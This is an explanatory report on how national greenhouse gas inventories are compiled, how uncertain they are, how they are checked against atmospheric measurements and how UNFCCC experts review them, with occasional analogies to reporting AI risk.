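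Climate scientists count land-use emissions differently. The *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest edition of an annual account of the world's carbon, uses bookkeeping models, which track the carbon that land gains and loses when people clear, log or replant it. Its estimate of net emissions in 2025 is 1.2 ± 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 4.4 ± 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide figure has fallen from roughly 6.6 billion tonnes a year in the four decades to 1999, according to Carbon Brief's *Why land-use emissions have fallen by a third this century*.

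*Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories for 2000–2020* (Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of estimates of how much carbon dioxide land emits and removes. Over those years, the global models gave an average net emission of 4.8 billion tonnes a year, while the national inventories added up to an average net removal of 1.9 billion. The gap of 6.7 billion tonnes was larger than the yearly emissions of the United States.

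Most of the gap between national inventories and the bookkeeping models comes from how they define a human-caused removal. Trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide. The bookkeeping models leave this extra growth out, and the carbon budget counts it as part of a natural land sink, which it estimates with other models. Most inventories include it wherever the forest is managed, because foresters can measure how much a tree has grown but can't tell why from those measurements. Countries also class far more forest as managed than the bookkeeping models do. When Grassi and colleagues added the estimated effect of environmental change on countries' managed forests to the bookkeeping results, the gap shrank to 0.3 billion tonnes. The match is probably this close partly by luck, since both sets of models are so uncertain, but it is strong evidence that the definitions explain most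 of the gap.

Both definitions are valid, but they are not interchangeable. Scientists use the models' definition to calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit under a given temperature limit. If governments' inventories added up to net zero, the world could still be emitting several billion tonnes a year by the models' definition. Researchers who check inventories against measurements of the atmosphere have to make a similar adjustment first. For example, *National greenhouse gas budgets reconciliation 2025* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2026) restricts its carbon dioxide estimates to managed land.

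### An exchange rate between gases

Compilers use methane's global warming potential like an exchange rate to convert tonnes of methane into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Paris rules require all parties to use the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. In that report, a tonne of methane is equivalent to 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 tonnes over 20 years. The 20-year value is higher because methane breaks down after a decade or so and does most of its warming early, while the 100-year value spreads that warming over many years when the methane is gone.

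The choice of conversion factor can make a large difference for New Zealand, which has large herds of cattle and sheep. Using a factor of 28, it reported methane worth 36.5 million tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent in 2024. That is 1.304 million tonnes of actual methane, which would be worth 109.5 million tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent with a factor of 84.

| New Zealand, 2024, without land use | 100-year value | 20-year value |
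|---|---|---|
| Methane (million tonnes CO₂-equivalent) | 36.5 | 109.5 |
| All other gases | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Total | 75.8 | 148.8 |
| Methane's share of the total | 48% | 74% |
| Change in the total since 1990 | +12% | +6% |

The calculation keeps the other gases at their 100-year values. This makes little difference, since the value for nitrous oxide is almost the same over both periods and fluorinated gases make up only 1.5 per cent of the total.

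With the 100-year value, New Zealand emits less than Belgium, which reported 98.0 million tonnes. With the 20-year value, it emits more, because Belgium's total rises only to 111.9 million. The 20-year value also halves the growth in New Zealand's emissions since 1990, because its methane emissions have hardly changed and giving them more weight makes the increase in carbon dioxide smaller relative to the total. A government free to choose could use the 100-year value to compare itself with its neighbours and the 20-year value to describe its progress.

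Physics can supply a value for each period, but the choice of period depends on how much someone cares about warming in the next two decades compared with warming later on. Herman (2024), in *Doomed to fail?*, cites researchers who prefer 20 years because most countries' net-zero dates are only 25 to 35 years away. Someone more worried about the temperature in 2150 would put more weight on carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries. The parties chose a period by agreement. They also required countries to report each gas in tonnes, so anyone who disagrees with the exchange rate can redo the sum, as the table above does.

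A single figure for AI risk would raise the same problem, and it would be harder to solve. To combine the risks of engineered pandemics and power grid failures, states would have to agree on how many grid failures equal one pandemic, and they would have nothing like atmospheric physics to narrow the range of answers.

### Revising earlier years

When a country improves its inventory methods, its new figures may no longer be comparable with its old ones. Suppose a country had a million dairy cows in 1990 and has 950,000 today, and new measurements raise its emission factor from 100 to 110 kilograms of methane per cow per year. If the compiler applied the new factor only to the latest year, emissions would seem to rise from 100,000 to 104,500 tonnes, although the herd has shrunk. The rules therefore call for a recalculation, in which the compiler applies the new factor to every year. This raises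 the 1990 figure to 110,000 tonnes and shows a fall of 5 per cent. Where the data for early years no longer exist, the guidelines offer ways to estimate them, such as interpolating between years with good data or substituting a related statistic.

These revisions happen all the time. In 2026, 41 Annex I parties changed their estimates for 1990, a year that was by then 36 years in the past. The UNFCCC sorts the changes by size:

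| Change in the estimate for 1990 | Parties, without land use | Parties, with land use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 per cent | 35 | 21 |
| 1–2 per cent | 5 | 12 |
| Over 2 per cent | 1 | 8 |

Excluding land use, the United Kingdom made the largest revision, a cut of 2.28 per cent. When land use is included, Finland lowered its 1990 total by 12.95 per cent and Iceland by 12.62 per cent, and the next largest change was Poland's, at 4.53 per cent. Some countries revised their figures upwards and others downwards, so the combined 1990 total for all Annex I parties changed little, from 12.84 to 12.82 billion tonnes excluding land use.

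Finland's revision came almost entirely from land, since its 1990 figure without land use changed by only 0.03 per cent. Finland's forests absorb much of what the rest of the country emits, leaving a net total of only 42.8 million tonnes for 1990. This is partly why a correction of about 6 million tonnes to the land estimates produced such a large percentage change. In Iceland, land was the source of nearly two-thirds of the 1990 total, so an error in the land estimates also has a large effect on the total.

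The Finnish case also shows what would go wrong without a full recalculation. Judging by the size of the revision, Finland's previous estimate for 1990 was about 49.2 million tonnes. Its latest figure for 2024 is 49.0 million. Someone comparing these two figures would conclude that net emissions had stayed level, whereas the consistent series shows a rise of 14.4 per cent.

Recalculation keeps the trend consistent, but it can change the starting point. If a country in Finland's position had promised to halve its 1990 net emissions, the revision would have lowered the permitted level from about 24.6 to 21.4 million tonnes without any decision by its government. Under the Paris rules, parties are to update the reference values for their targets when they recalculate, as appropriate, and to explain and justify each recalculation. Other governments can then see whether a revision came from better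 data or happened to make a target easier.

### Herman's case against the inventories

Herman studied the figures of 43 Annex I parties from 1990 to 2021 and argues that countries' inventories are not readily comparable despite these rules.

Countries convert gases to carbon dioxide equivalents at different rates. Herman reports that, among countries using a 100-year horizon in their latest submissions, 47 per cent took their values from the Fifth Assessment Report, 26 per cent from the Fourth and 25 per cent from the Second. Herman also reports that the methane values in use range from 21 to 83. Mixing these values would distort comparisons. Replacing the Fourth Report's methane value of 25 with 28 raises New Zealand's 2024 total by about 5 per cent and Japan's by 0.3 per cent.

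But the complaint doesn't fit Herman's own data well. From 2015, Annex I parties had to use the Fourth Report's 100-year values, and each yearly submission covers the whole period since 1990. A series that runs to 2021 should therefore use the same methane value throughout. All parties to the Paris Agreement have since had to switch to the Fifth Report's values. Anyone who takes figures from documents of different dates still faces the problem, and can fix it by going back to the tonnes of each gas.

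Herman's second complaint is that lower-emitting countries may be deriving their methane estimates as a percentage of their total emissions instead of compiling them separately. The study bases this on how closely countries' ranking by emissions of each gas matches their ranking by total emissions, measured by Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. For methane, the correlation was 0.975 among lower-emitting countries and 0.907 among higher-emitting ones, and Herman finds the higher emitters' figure more in line with expectations.

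Even perfect inventories would be expected to show high correlations, because big countries emit more of everything. In the 2024 figures from the UNFCCC's 2026 compilation, ranking the 41 individual countries with data by methane and by total emissions gives a correlation of 0.96. Yet methane makes up 3 per cent of the total in Japan and 48 per cent in New Zealand, so the correlation is high even though countries show the differences in economic structure that Herman expected to find. Carbon dioxide, for which Herman's correlations exceed 0.99, also accounts for about four-fifths of the total it is compared with.

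The suggestion that small emitters calculate their methane emissions as a fixed share of the total is also wrong for at least some of them. If Norway did this, its methane and carbon dioxide emissions would rise and fall together, but between 1990 and 2024 its carbon dioxide emissions rose by 6.8 per cent while its methane emissions fell by 31.8 per cent. Herman acknowledges that correlations in such data can be spurious and that the study does not prove fundamental flaws in the UNFCCC's data.

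The countries that Herman's sample leaves out would make a better case against comparability. Under the Paris rules, developing countries that need flexibility may report three gases instead of seven, and may begin their yearly series in 2020 as long as they also cover the reference year for their target. They decide whether they need these concessions, and reviewers may not question the decision. A total from such a country may omit fluorinated gases that a developed country's total includes. These gases made up only 2.0 per cent of Annex I emissions in 2024, so the omission would matter little for most single-year comparisons. The shorter series matters more, because nobody can compare two countries' progress since 1990 if one of them has no estimate for that year.

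## How uncertain the figures are, and how they compare with the atmosphere

When compilers report an emission, they also estimate its 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. If a country reports 100 million tonnes ± 5 per cent, its true emissions probably lie between 95 and 105 million tonnes. *Uncertainties* (Frey, Penman and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of the 2006 guidelines, treats the range mainly as a guide to which estimates a country should improve first. The range plays no part in deciding whether a country has met its target.

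The range for an emission factor describes uncertainty about the average. Suppose researchers measure the methane from 25 cows and find an average of 100 kilograms a year, with a standard deviation of 20. Individual cows will often differ from the average by 20 kilograms or more, but the standard error of the average is only 20 ÷ √25, or 4 kilograms, which gives a 95 per cent range of about ± 8. With 100 cows, the range would be about ± 4. The calculation is valid only if the cows represent the national herd. Measuring more animals on the same well-run research farm would narrow the range but would not correct for differences between that farm and the national herd.

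### Combining uncertainties with two formulas

The simpler of the two methods in the guidelines, Approach 1, uses standard formulas for the propagation of errors. For a product, such as activity data times an emission factor, the formula is:

U(product) = √(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

For a sum, such as a national total, it is:

U(sum) = √[(U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)² + … + (Uₙxₙ)²] ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Each U is a percentage uncertainty (the number after the ± sign), and each x is the emissions from one source. The terms are squared because the errors are assumed to be independent. One estimate may be too high while another is too low, so the errors partly cancel in the total.

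The table applies the formulas to an invented country with three sources. Emissions are in thousand tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent.

| Source | Emissions | Activity data | Emission factor | Combined | Combined, in thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power, CO₂ | 800 | ± 2% | ± 5% | ± 5.4% | ± 43 |
| Cattle digestion, methane | 150 | ± 5% | ± 20% | ± 20.6% | ± 31 |
| Farm soils, nitrous oxide | 50 | ± 10% | ± 100% | ± 100.5% | ± 50 |
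| Total | 1,000 | | | ± 7.3% | ± 73 |

For coal, the product formula gives √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 per cent, or 43,000 tonnes. For the total, the sum formula gives √(43² + 31² + 50²) = 73 thousand tonnes, whereas adding the three uncertainties would give 124 thousand. Soils produce 5 per cent of the emissions but account for nearly half of the sum under the square root, so they would come first in a key category analysis weighted by uncertainty.

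A trend is often less uncertain than the total for any one year. Suppose that coal emissions were 1,000,000 tonnes in 1990 and are 800,000 tonnes now. If the compiler uses the same emission factor for both years and it is 5 per cent too high, both totals are 5 per cent too high, but the fall is still 20 per cent. Errors in the activity data usually differ from year to year, so they still affect the trend. If each year's activity data are uncertain by 2 per cent, the trend is uncertain by 0.8 × √2 × 2, or about 2.3 percentage points. A promise to cut emissions by a fifth is therefore easier to check than a promise to emit no more than 800,000 tonnes.

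Frey and colleagues report that, by Approach 1, the United Kingdom's total for 2003 was uncertain by about ± 17 per cent, but its 13 per cent fall since 1990 was uncertain by only about 2 percentage points. Finland's total for 2003 was similarly uncertain, at ± 16 per cent, but its trend was uncertain by ± 19 percentage points. Changes in the carbon stored on land dominated the Finnish uncertainty, and errors in those estimates probably cancel less well between years.

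### Monte Carlo simulation

The two formulas work best when the errors are independent and fairly small, with a standard deviation below about 30 per cent of the mean. That corresponds to roughly ± 60 per cent in the table, so the soils, at ± 100 per cent, are too uncertain for the formulas. Taken literally, ± 100 per cent means that the soils might emit nothing and cannot emit much more than twice the estimate. Frey and colleagues describe a case in which a nominal ± 100 per cent becomes −65 to +126 per cent after correction. For the soils in the table, the same correction would give a range of about 18,000 to 113,000 tonnes.

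Approach 2, Monte Carlo simulation, avoids the problem by recalculating the inventory thousands of times. The compiler first gives every input a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. A computer then picks a random value from each curve, calculates the total, stores it and starts again. In one run it might pick coal data that are 1 per cent high, a coal factor that is 3 per cent low and a soil factor twice the central estimate, which gives a total of 1.03 million tonnes. After 10,000 runs, the compiler sets aside the 250 lowest and 250 highest totals, and the range of the rest is the 95 per cent interval.

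Simulation can also handle correlated errors. Suppose a country divides its cattle into two groups with equal emissions and applies the same factor, uncertain by ± 20 per cent, to both. The sum formula treats the errors as independent and gives ± 14 per cent for the whole herd. But a factor that is too high for one group is too high for the other, so the correct answer is ± 20 per cent. A simulation can account for this by using the same random value of the factor for both groups. Frey and colleagues recommend simulation when uncertainties are large or lopsided, when the calculation is complex, when errors are correlated, or when uncertainties change from year to year.

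For the British inventory of 2003, simulation gave a range from 6 per cent below the estimate to 17 per cent above it. The upper limit matched the one from the formulas, but the lower limit was much closer to the estimate, because emissions from very uncertain sources cannot fall below zero. For Finland, the simulated range of −14 to +15 per cent was almost the same as the ±16 per cent from the formulas.

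Both approaches remain in use. The UNFCCC's training slides, *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025), cover both, and the consultancy Ricardo's report on the British inventory, *UK NID 2025* (2025), compares their results. The IPCC's *Uncertainties* (2019), an update of the 2006 chapter, adds a worked simulation of methane from livestock digestion.

### From fossil fuels to soils

The default factors in the 2006 guidelines come with ranges of their own, which show how much uncertainty varies among sources.

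| Source | Default factor | Range | Range in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ from natural gas | 56.1 t/TJ | 54.3 to 58.3 | −3 to +4 |
| CO₂ from lignite | 101 t/TJ | 91 to 115 | −10 to +14 |
| Methane from cattle digestion (Tier 1) | varies by region | | ± 30 to ± 50 |
| Nitrous oxide from fertilised soil | 1% of the nitrogen applied | 0.3% to 3% | −70 to +200 |

Estimates of fossil carbon dioxide have the narrowest uncertainty ranges because these emissions depend mainly on the carbon in the fuel. The amount of fuel is also well known, since companies pay for it and governments tax it. Even lignite, the most variable of the common coals, has a fairly narrow range, and Germany's own emission factor of 111 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule falls inside it.

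Soil microbes produce nitrous oxide in amounts that depend on moisture, temperature and soil type. Much of a year's emission can come in short bursts after rain, and measurements that miss those days will give an average that is far too low. Even when the amount of fertiliser is known exactly, the estimated emission has a tenfold range. If farmers spread 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen, the default emission factor gives about 1,570 tonnes of nitrous oxide, with a range of about 470 to 4,700 tonnes.

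A large percentage error in one gas may have little effect on the total. The UK government's *Annual statement of emissions for 2024* puts carbon dioxide at 297.3 million tonnes, excluding land use, and nitrous oxide at 19.6 million tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent. A 1 per cent error in the carbon dioxide figure would be about as large as a 15 per cent error in the nitrous oxide figure.

Land use raises a further difficulty, because its net figure is often a small difference between a large gain and a large loss. Frey and colleagues summarise an American study of carbon in farm soils between 1982 and 1997, which used 50,000 simulation runs. Mineral soils gained an average of 10.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, with a range of 6.5 to 15.3 million. Drained, peaty soils lost 9.4 million, with a range of 6.4 to 13.3 million. The researchers knew each figure to within about 40 per cent.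 The net gain was 1.4 million tonnes, but if the errors are independent, the sum formula makes that uncertain by ± 5.6 million, so the soils as a whole could have been absorbing carbon or releasing it.

### Asking experts when data are missing

Many uncertainty ranges are based on judgement because the measurements needed to calculate them don't exist. The IPCC notes that under the 1996 guidelines, national experts assess the range whenever there is too little information for statistics. Experts can also supply a missing emission factor or activity figure. In *Approaches to Data Collection*, Eggleston, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) treat such estimates as a last resort, after existing statistics, new measurements and surveys, and related data that can stand in for the missing figure. But they also call expert judgement on methods and data "ultimately the basis of all inventory development",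 since someone has to decide which numbers to trust.

Compilers look for experts in government, industry, trade associations, technical institutes and universities. The IPCC's *Quantifying Uncertainties in Practice*, part of its 2000 good practice guidance, describes a five-step interview called the Stanford/SRI protocol. The interviewer first explains the purpose and the common biases, and looks for biases in the expert. The two then define exactly what they are estimating, including the country, year and source, and review the relevant data and theory. The expert gives numbers only after this. Finally, the interviewer turns the answers into a probability distribution and asks whether it represents what the expert meant.

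The guidance uses methane from power plants as its example. The interviewer asks for a value that the true figure has only a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding, and then asks what conditions at a plant could produce a value that high. The interviewer then asks the same questions about the low end, and perhaps the middle. If the expert prefers to judge start-up, part load and full load separately, the interviewer combines the answers. Drawing a graph during the interview helps reveal inconsistencies.

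The interviewer asks for the extremes before the centre because people who name a best estimate first tend to stay too close to it when they set the limits. Reviewing the evidence beforehand counters the tendency to rely on whatever comes most easily to mind. The IPCC prefers to interview experts one at a time because group dynamics can introduce other biases. If experts disagree, Frey and colleagues advise against pressing them for a consensus and want compilers to consider the full range of their answers.

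Deliberate bias is harder to control. An expert may want to influence the result, protect an earlier position or serve an employer, and an inventory agency may choose someone who will tell it what it wants to hear. The IPCC's main answer is to select experts carefully, which is a weak safeguard when the agency does the selecting. Records provide a second one. For each judgement, the compiler files:

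- a reference number and the date
- the expert's name and background
- the quantity and the reasoning behind the high, low and central values
- the resulting distribution
- any outside reviewers and their findings
- the compiler's approval.

A later compiler or reviewer can then challenge the reasoning as well as the number. But none of the five steps tests experts on questions with known answers, so a compiler cannot tell whether a particular expert's 95 per cent ranges contain the truth 95 per cent of the time or only half the time. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and those asked about AI risk would have far fewer measurements to correct them.

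### Inferring emissions from the air

Both approaches to uncertainty deal with random error. Compilers are supposed to correct known biases beforehand. If a country's timber statistics are known to be 5 per cent too low, for instance, the compiler raises the estimate before calculating its range. A bias that nobody has noticed stays in the estimate, and the range does not account for it.

Measurements of the atmosphere can reveal such errors, because gas from a source that compilers have missed still reaches the instruments. The UK government (2017) describes Britain's system. Monitoring stations frequently record the concentration of each gas. A transport model, NAME, uses the Met Office's weather data to simulate how emissions spread through the air. A second program, InTEM, then works backwards to find the pattern of emissions that best matches the measurements, which scientists call an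 inversion.

A simple case has two regions, A and B, and one station. On Monday the wind reaches the station from A alone, and methane is 30 parts per billion above background. According to the transport model, each thousand tonnes a day from A adds 10 parts per billion, so A emits 3,000 tonnes a day. On Tuesday the wind crosses both regions, and methane is 35 parts per billion above background. In that day's weather, each thousand tonnes a day adds 5 parts per billion if it comes from A and 10 if it comes from B. A's 3,000 tonnes therefore account for 15 of the 35. B accounts for the other 20, so it emits 2,000 tonnes a day.

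The example also shows how an inversion can go wrong. If each thousand tonnes from A actually adds only 8 parts per billion on Monday, A emits 3,750 tonnes, 25 per cent more than the inversion estimate. An error of 3 parts per billion in the background level would change the result for A by 10 per cent. Real inversions must also estimate emissions from many places with few stations. Modellers usually start from a map of expected emissions, often drawn from an inventory, and adjust it to fit the measurements. Where measurements are sparse, the result stays close to the starting map, so if that map came from the inventory, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the inventory is right.

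Britain publishes these comparisons with its inventory, in an annex by Ricardo. The annex compares total emissions other than carbon dioxide for 2012 to 2024 and has separate sections on ten hydrofluorocarbons and four perfluorocarbons, two families of industrial gases. These gases suit the method because they have almost no natural sources. Carbon dioxide is much harder to check this way because plants and soils take up and release so much of it that the signal from fossil fuels is hard to isolate. Comparisons on land must also allow for the different definitions of a human-caused removal.

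### Where the inventories held up

The UK inventory's methane figures agree fairly well with atmospheric measurements. Lunt, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Atmospheric observations consistent with reported decline in the UK's methane emissions (2013–2020)*, analysed eight years of continuous measurements with two inversion methods, which gave average emissions of 2.10 ± 0.09 and 2.12 ± 0.26 million tonnes a year. The inventory's average for 2013 to 2019 was 2.23 million, about 5 or 6 per cent higher. But emissions fell by 2 to 3 per cent a year in the inversions, compared with 1 per cent in the inventory.

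The inversion method partly determines whether the inventory agrees with the atmosphere here. The inventory's figure lies outside the ± 0.09 range but well inside the ± 0.26 range, although both ranges come from the same measurements. An inversion's stated uncertainty thus depends on how modellers treat errors, much as an inventory's does. The national average was otherwise robust, since two stations led to the same conclusions as the full network of six, though with wider ranges. The results for Scotland changed with the set-up, which suggests that the network was too sparse there.

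The inventory did much worse on HFC-134a, a refrigerant common in car air conditioning. Say, Manning and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations*, inferred emissions for 1995 to 2012. By 2010 the inventory figure was almost twice theirs, a gap of 3.9 million tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent (range 3.2 to 4.3 million). They questioned several assumptions in the model behind the inventory, above all the rate at which garages refill car air conditioners. The gap was well under 1 per cent of Britain's total emissions, too small to find by looking at the total.

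For methane from oil and gas, inventories have tended to be too low. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation using high resolution inversions of satellite observations* (Shen, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) used 22 months of data from TROPOMI, a satellite instrument that detects methane from the sunlight the gas absorbs. It estimated that the world's oil and gas industry emitted 62.7 ± 11.5 million tonnes a year, about 30 per cent more than countries had reported to the UNFCCC. This implies a reported total of about 48 million tonnes, which is below the satellite estimate's range. Most of the shortfall came from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan. But a satellite measures all the methane in the air below it, so how much is attributed to gas wells rather than nearby cattle or wetlands depends partly on the emissions maps used as a starting point.

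Measurements on the ground support the finding for the United States and suggest a cause. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, measured emissions at individual facilities, checked the results with aircraft and scaled them up to the whole country. They estimated 2015 emissions at 13 ± 2 million tonnes of methane, about 60 per cent above the official inventory. They think inventory methods miss gas that escapes when equipment malfunctions. An emission factor measured at sites in normal operation would leave out these leaks, however many sites the researchers visited.

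### Following the method and being right

In a different kind of case, a country departs from the agreed method. Britain has no usable data on the waste it sent to landfill before 1997, so compilers used to work backwards from that year with household and employment statistics. The UK government's *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics*, a notice of changes for 2026, reports that an external review found this method inconsistent with the IPCC guidelines. Compilers now estimate the missing data from gross domestic product, which is also an indirect measure of waste. The review's finding concerned compliance with the guidelines and did not establish whether the old figures were too high or too low.

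Agreement among countries' methods does not prove that their figures are accurate either, as the example of the two African dairy herds showed. If gas producers all use emission factors from equipment in good working order, they will all miss the largest leaks. The guidelines can also contain errors, which a government that follows them faithfully will reproduce. For carbon in forest soils, the guidelines differ in substance from some of the published research.

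Only evidence from outside the inventory can show whether a figure is right. That evidence is strongest for the industrial gases, which make up about 2 per cent of British emissions, and useful for methane. It is weakest for carbon dioxide, which makes up about four-fifths, so confidence in the carbon dioxide figure still depends mainly on fuel statistics and chemistry. States with a common method for estimating AI risk could check whether each had followed it and whether their results agreed, but they could not check their estimates of a catastrophe against measurements before it happened.

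## What international expert reviewers check, and what their checking changes

When a government submits its inventory, specialists from other countries check whether it followed the agreed method. These reviews began as a trial in 2000. They have been mandatory for Annex I parties since 2003, according to the UNFCCC's *Review Process*, and the Paris Agreement has extended them to developing countries.

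### From submission to published report

The review of Japan's 2022 submission shows how long the process takes. The inventory covered 1990 to 2020. It stopped at 2020 because Annex I parties have until mid-April to report on the year before last. Reviewers met in Tokyo from 29 August to 3 September 2022. According to the UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2023), their report came out on 28 February 2023, about 26 months after the end of the latest year it covered. Ireland, whose review took place later that September, waited almost eight months for its report.

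The convention's secretariat makes the first checks. It publishes a status report on whether the inventory arrived on time, complete and in the right format. It also writes an assessment report, which only the government and the reviewers see, on possible problems in the figures. Staff look for these problems by comparing the country's tables with its earlier submissions and with those of other countries. One program shows the emission factors implied by each country's figures, and another searches for statistical outliers. If one country's dairy cows appeared to emit 60 kilograms of methane each a year and those of similar countries 120, the reviewers would ask why. The cows might give little milk, or the compiler might have left part of the herd out of the calculation.

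*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016) describes the next steps. Before they meet, the reviewers read the inventory report and the government's replies to the secretariat's list, and draft their own questions. They then work together for six full days, in frequent contact with the national compilers, and finish with a first draft that lists every issue they have found. The government responds, the team prepares a final draft, and the government comments again before the report is final.

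Six days are too few to check every figure. Reviewers therefore concentrate on key categories, recalculations, planned improvements and problems that earlier reviews raised.

Japan had an in-country review, in which a team visits a single government. The team has one expert each for energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, and a generalist for issues that span these sectors. In a centralized review, about twice as many experts meet at the secretariat's offices in Bonn and review three to five countries in the same week. In 2022, 37 of the 38 reviews were centralized. Desk reviews, which experts carry out from home, are rare.

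### Who the reviewers are

Governments and international organisations nominate experts to a roster. In September 2023 the roster listed 2,535 inventory specialists, of whom 529 had passed the examinations for reviewing Annex I inventories. The secretariat invited 181 experts that year and 51 declined, for reasons that included workload and lack of money. Of the 127 who served, 57 came from developing countries and 70 from Annex I parties.

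Two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I party and one from a developing country, guide each team and are responsible for applying the rules the same way to every country. The lead reviewers of all the teams also meet once a year to discuss how to make reviews more consistent.

New reviewers have to take a course and pass examinations. In 2023, 43 people took the course with an instructor, 20 sat the examinations and 13 qualified. The secretariat also offers a course on complex models and higher-tier methods, but nobody took it in that reporting period. This gap is worrying because a reviewer can check a Tier 1 estimate with a calculator but has to understand a Tier 3 model to judge its results.

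Many reviewers also compile their own country's inventory. The UNFCCC counts this as an advantage because reviewers take good ideas home and governments are more likely to accept findings from government-nominated experts. It could also make reviewers lenient, since the colleagues whose inventories they review this year may later review theirs. Mixed teams reduce that risk but probably don't remove it.

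Reviewers can also see some data that the public cannot, such as emissions marked "C" (confidential) in the reporting tables. The parties have adopted a code of practice for such data, and since 2004 the secretariat has had procedures for receiving and handling it and for giving reviewers access. Every reviewer signs an agreement to protect it. Reviewers of AI risk reports would need stricter rules, because details of how a model could help someone build a weapon are dangerous as well as commercially valuable.

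### What reviewers test

Reviewers test whether an inventory conforms to the agreed rules. Pulles points out that they do not compare it with independent measurements. Gillenwater (2019), in *What reforms does the UNFCCC Expert Review Process need*, likens them to compliance inspectors, but they inspect only documents and calculations. An inventory can therefore pass through many reviews with a large error in it. Britain's estimate of its HFC-134a emissions in 2010 was almost twice what Say and colleagues inferred from atmospheric measurements, although reviews had been mandatory for seven years by then.

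Reviewers make a recommendation when a country has not met a binding requirement, and an encouragement when it has not followed a voluntary one. For example, a country might use Tier 1 for methane from cattle digestion even though this is one of its key categories. The UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) set out what reviewers should do:

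- If the inventory document explains that the country lacked the resources for a better method, they encourage it to make every effort to use one.
- If the country gives a documented explanation only during the review, they also recommend that it add this to the inventory document.
- If it gives no such explanation, they recommend that it use an appropriate method or document its reasons for not doing so.

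The reported methane could be the same and equally wrong in all three cases. The external review of Britain's landfill emissions estimates likewise found fault with the method without establishing whether the estimates were wrong.

The Paris rules also bar reviewers from judging whether a country's target is adequate. Some countries promise deeper cuts on condition that they receive finance or technology. Lead reviewers agreed in May 2026 that the country itself should say whether its conditions have been met, according to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). Reviewers can ask for this information if it is missing, but they do not assess whether it is correct.

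### What 4,000 working days a year changed

Pulles, who has been a lead reviewer, studied how much work the reviews took and how much they changed the figures. The estimate of the work comes from a questionnaire sent to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff in early 2016, which 46 people answered. From their replies, Pulles put the work at about 150 working days for an in-country review and 83 for each country in a centralized one. There were 40 to 44 reviews a year, about a fifth of them in-country. With 8 in-country and 34 centralized reviews, the total is:

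8 × 150 + 34 × 83 ≈ 4,000 working days

Secretariat staff did about a quarter of this work. The estimate is rough because fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and only six respondents had been review officers, the staff who support the teams.

Pulles compared each Annex I party's estimates for 2008 across its submissions from 2010 to 2014 to see what the reviews changed. A hypothetical country might have reported 100.0, 100.8, 99.5, 100.3 and 99.9 million tonnes. The standard deviation of these figures is about 0.5 million tonnes, or 0.5 per cent. If the country's stated uncertainty is ± 5 per cent, all five estimates lie well within that range of one another.

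Excluding land use, at least 60 per cent of national totals varied by no more than a few per cent from one submission to the next, and the larger variations were mainly in countries with low emissions. Stated uncertainties for national totals are generally between 3 and 8 per cent. Estimates for individual sectors varied two to three times as much as the totals, roughly as they would if the changes were random. If ten sectors of similar size change independently, the percentage variation in their sum is smaller than in each sector by a factor of √10, or about 3. Most of these changes between submissions were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, and increases were as common as decreases.

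Land use was the exception. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported net emissions from land for 2008 in some submissions and net removals in others. Successive review teams had accepted these swings, so Pulles thought the IPCC's guidance was either underdeveloped or open to conflicting interpretations. Pulles suggested that if the science itself was too uncertain, it would be better to leave land use out of reporting.

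Pulles concluded that the reviews had not significantly changed the reported emissions and that the process was partly a case of "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut". On this view, no one can show that a new estimate is closer to the truth if it falls within the uncertainty range of the old one.

The study shows that national totals hardly changed over those years, but the conclusion about accuracy goes too far. Successive inventories share most of their data and emission factors, and therefore most of their errors, so their totals would be close whether or not the inventories were improving. And if reviewers find that a compiler has counted a cement works twice, removing the duplicate makes the total more accurate, even if the works accounts for only 0.5 per cent of it.

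The period also matters, because by 2010 reviews had been mandatory for seven years and countries may already have fixed their worst mistakes. Pulles sensibly excluded submissions from before 2007 because the review process was still developing, but reviewers probably had the most to correct in those years.

On the other hand, the study may overstate the influence of foreign reviewers. It treats recalculations mostly as responses to reviews, including domestic ones, but compilers also recalculate when they get new data.

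### Confidence and deterrence

Pulles accepts that reviews can have value without changing the totals. They give governments confidence in one another's figures and may deter cheating, since a government is less likely to falsify tables it expects foreign experts to examine. Deterrence is hard to detect because, where it works, there are no false figures to correct.

The balance between upward and downward revisions is weak evidence about cheating. If governments had been hiding emissions and reviewers had been finding them, most revisions would have been upward. They were not, so either few governments hid much or reviewers failed to notice. The data cannot show whether fear of review kept governments honest.

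Pulles also credits reviews with making inventories more transparent and complete, citing the growing length of the accompanying reports. Length is weak evidence, since a long report can still omit an important assumption.

Later accounts are more favourable to review but rely on experience and opinion. In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (2019), Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, including Pulles, say they have seen material improvements in reported information as a direct result of reviews. The two papers are compatible if reviews mostly improved documentation and coverage and had little effect on the totals. In the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 parties mention review results and learning from other countries as useful for finding gaps in their capacity.

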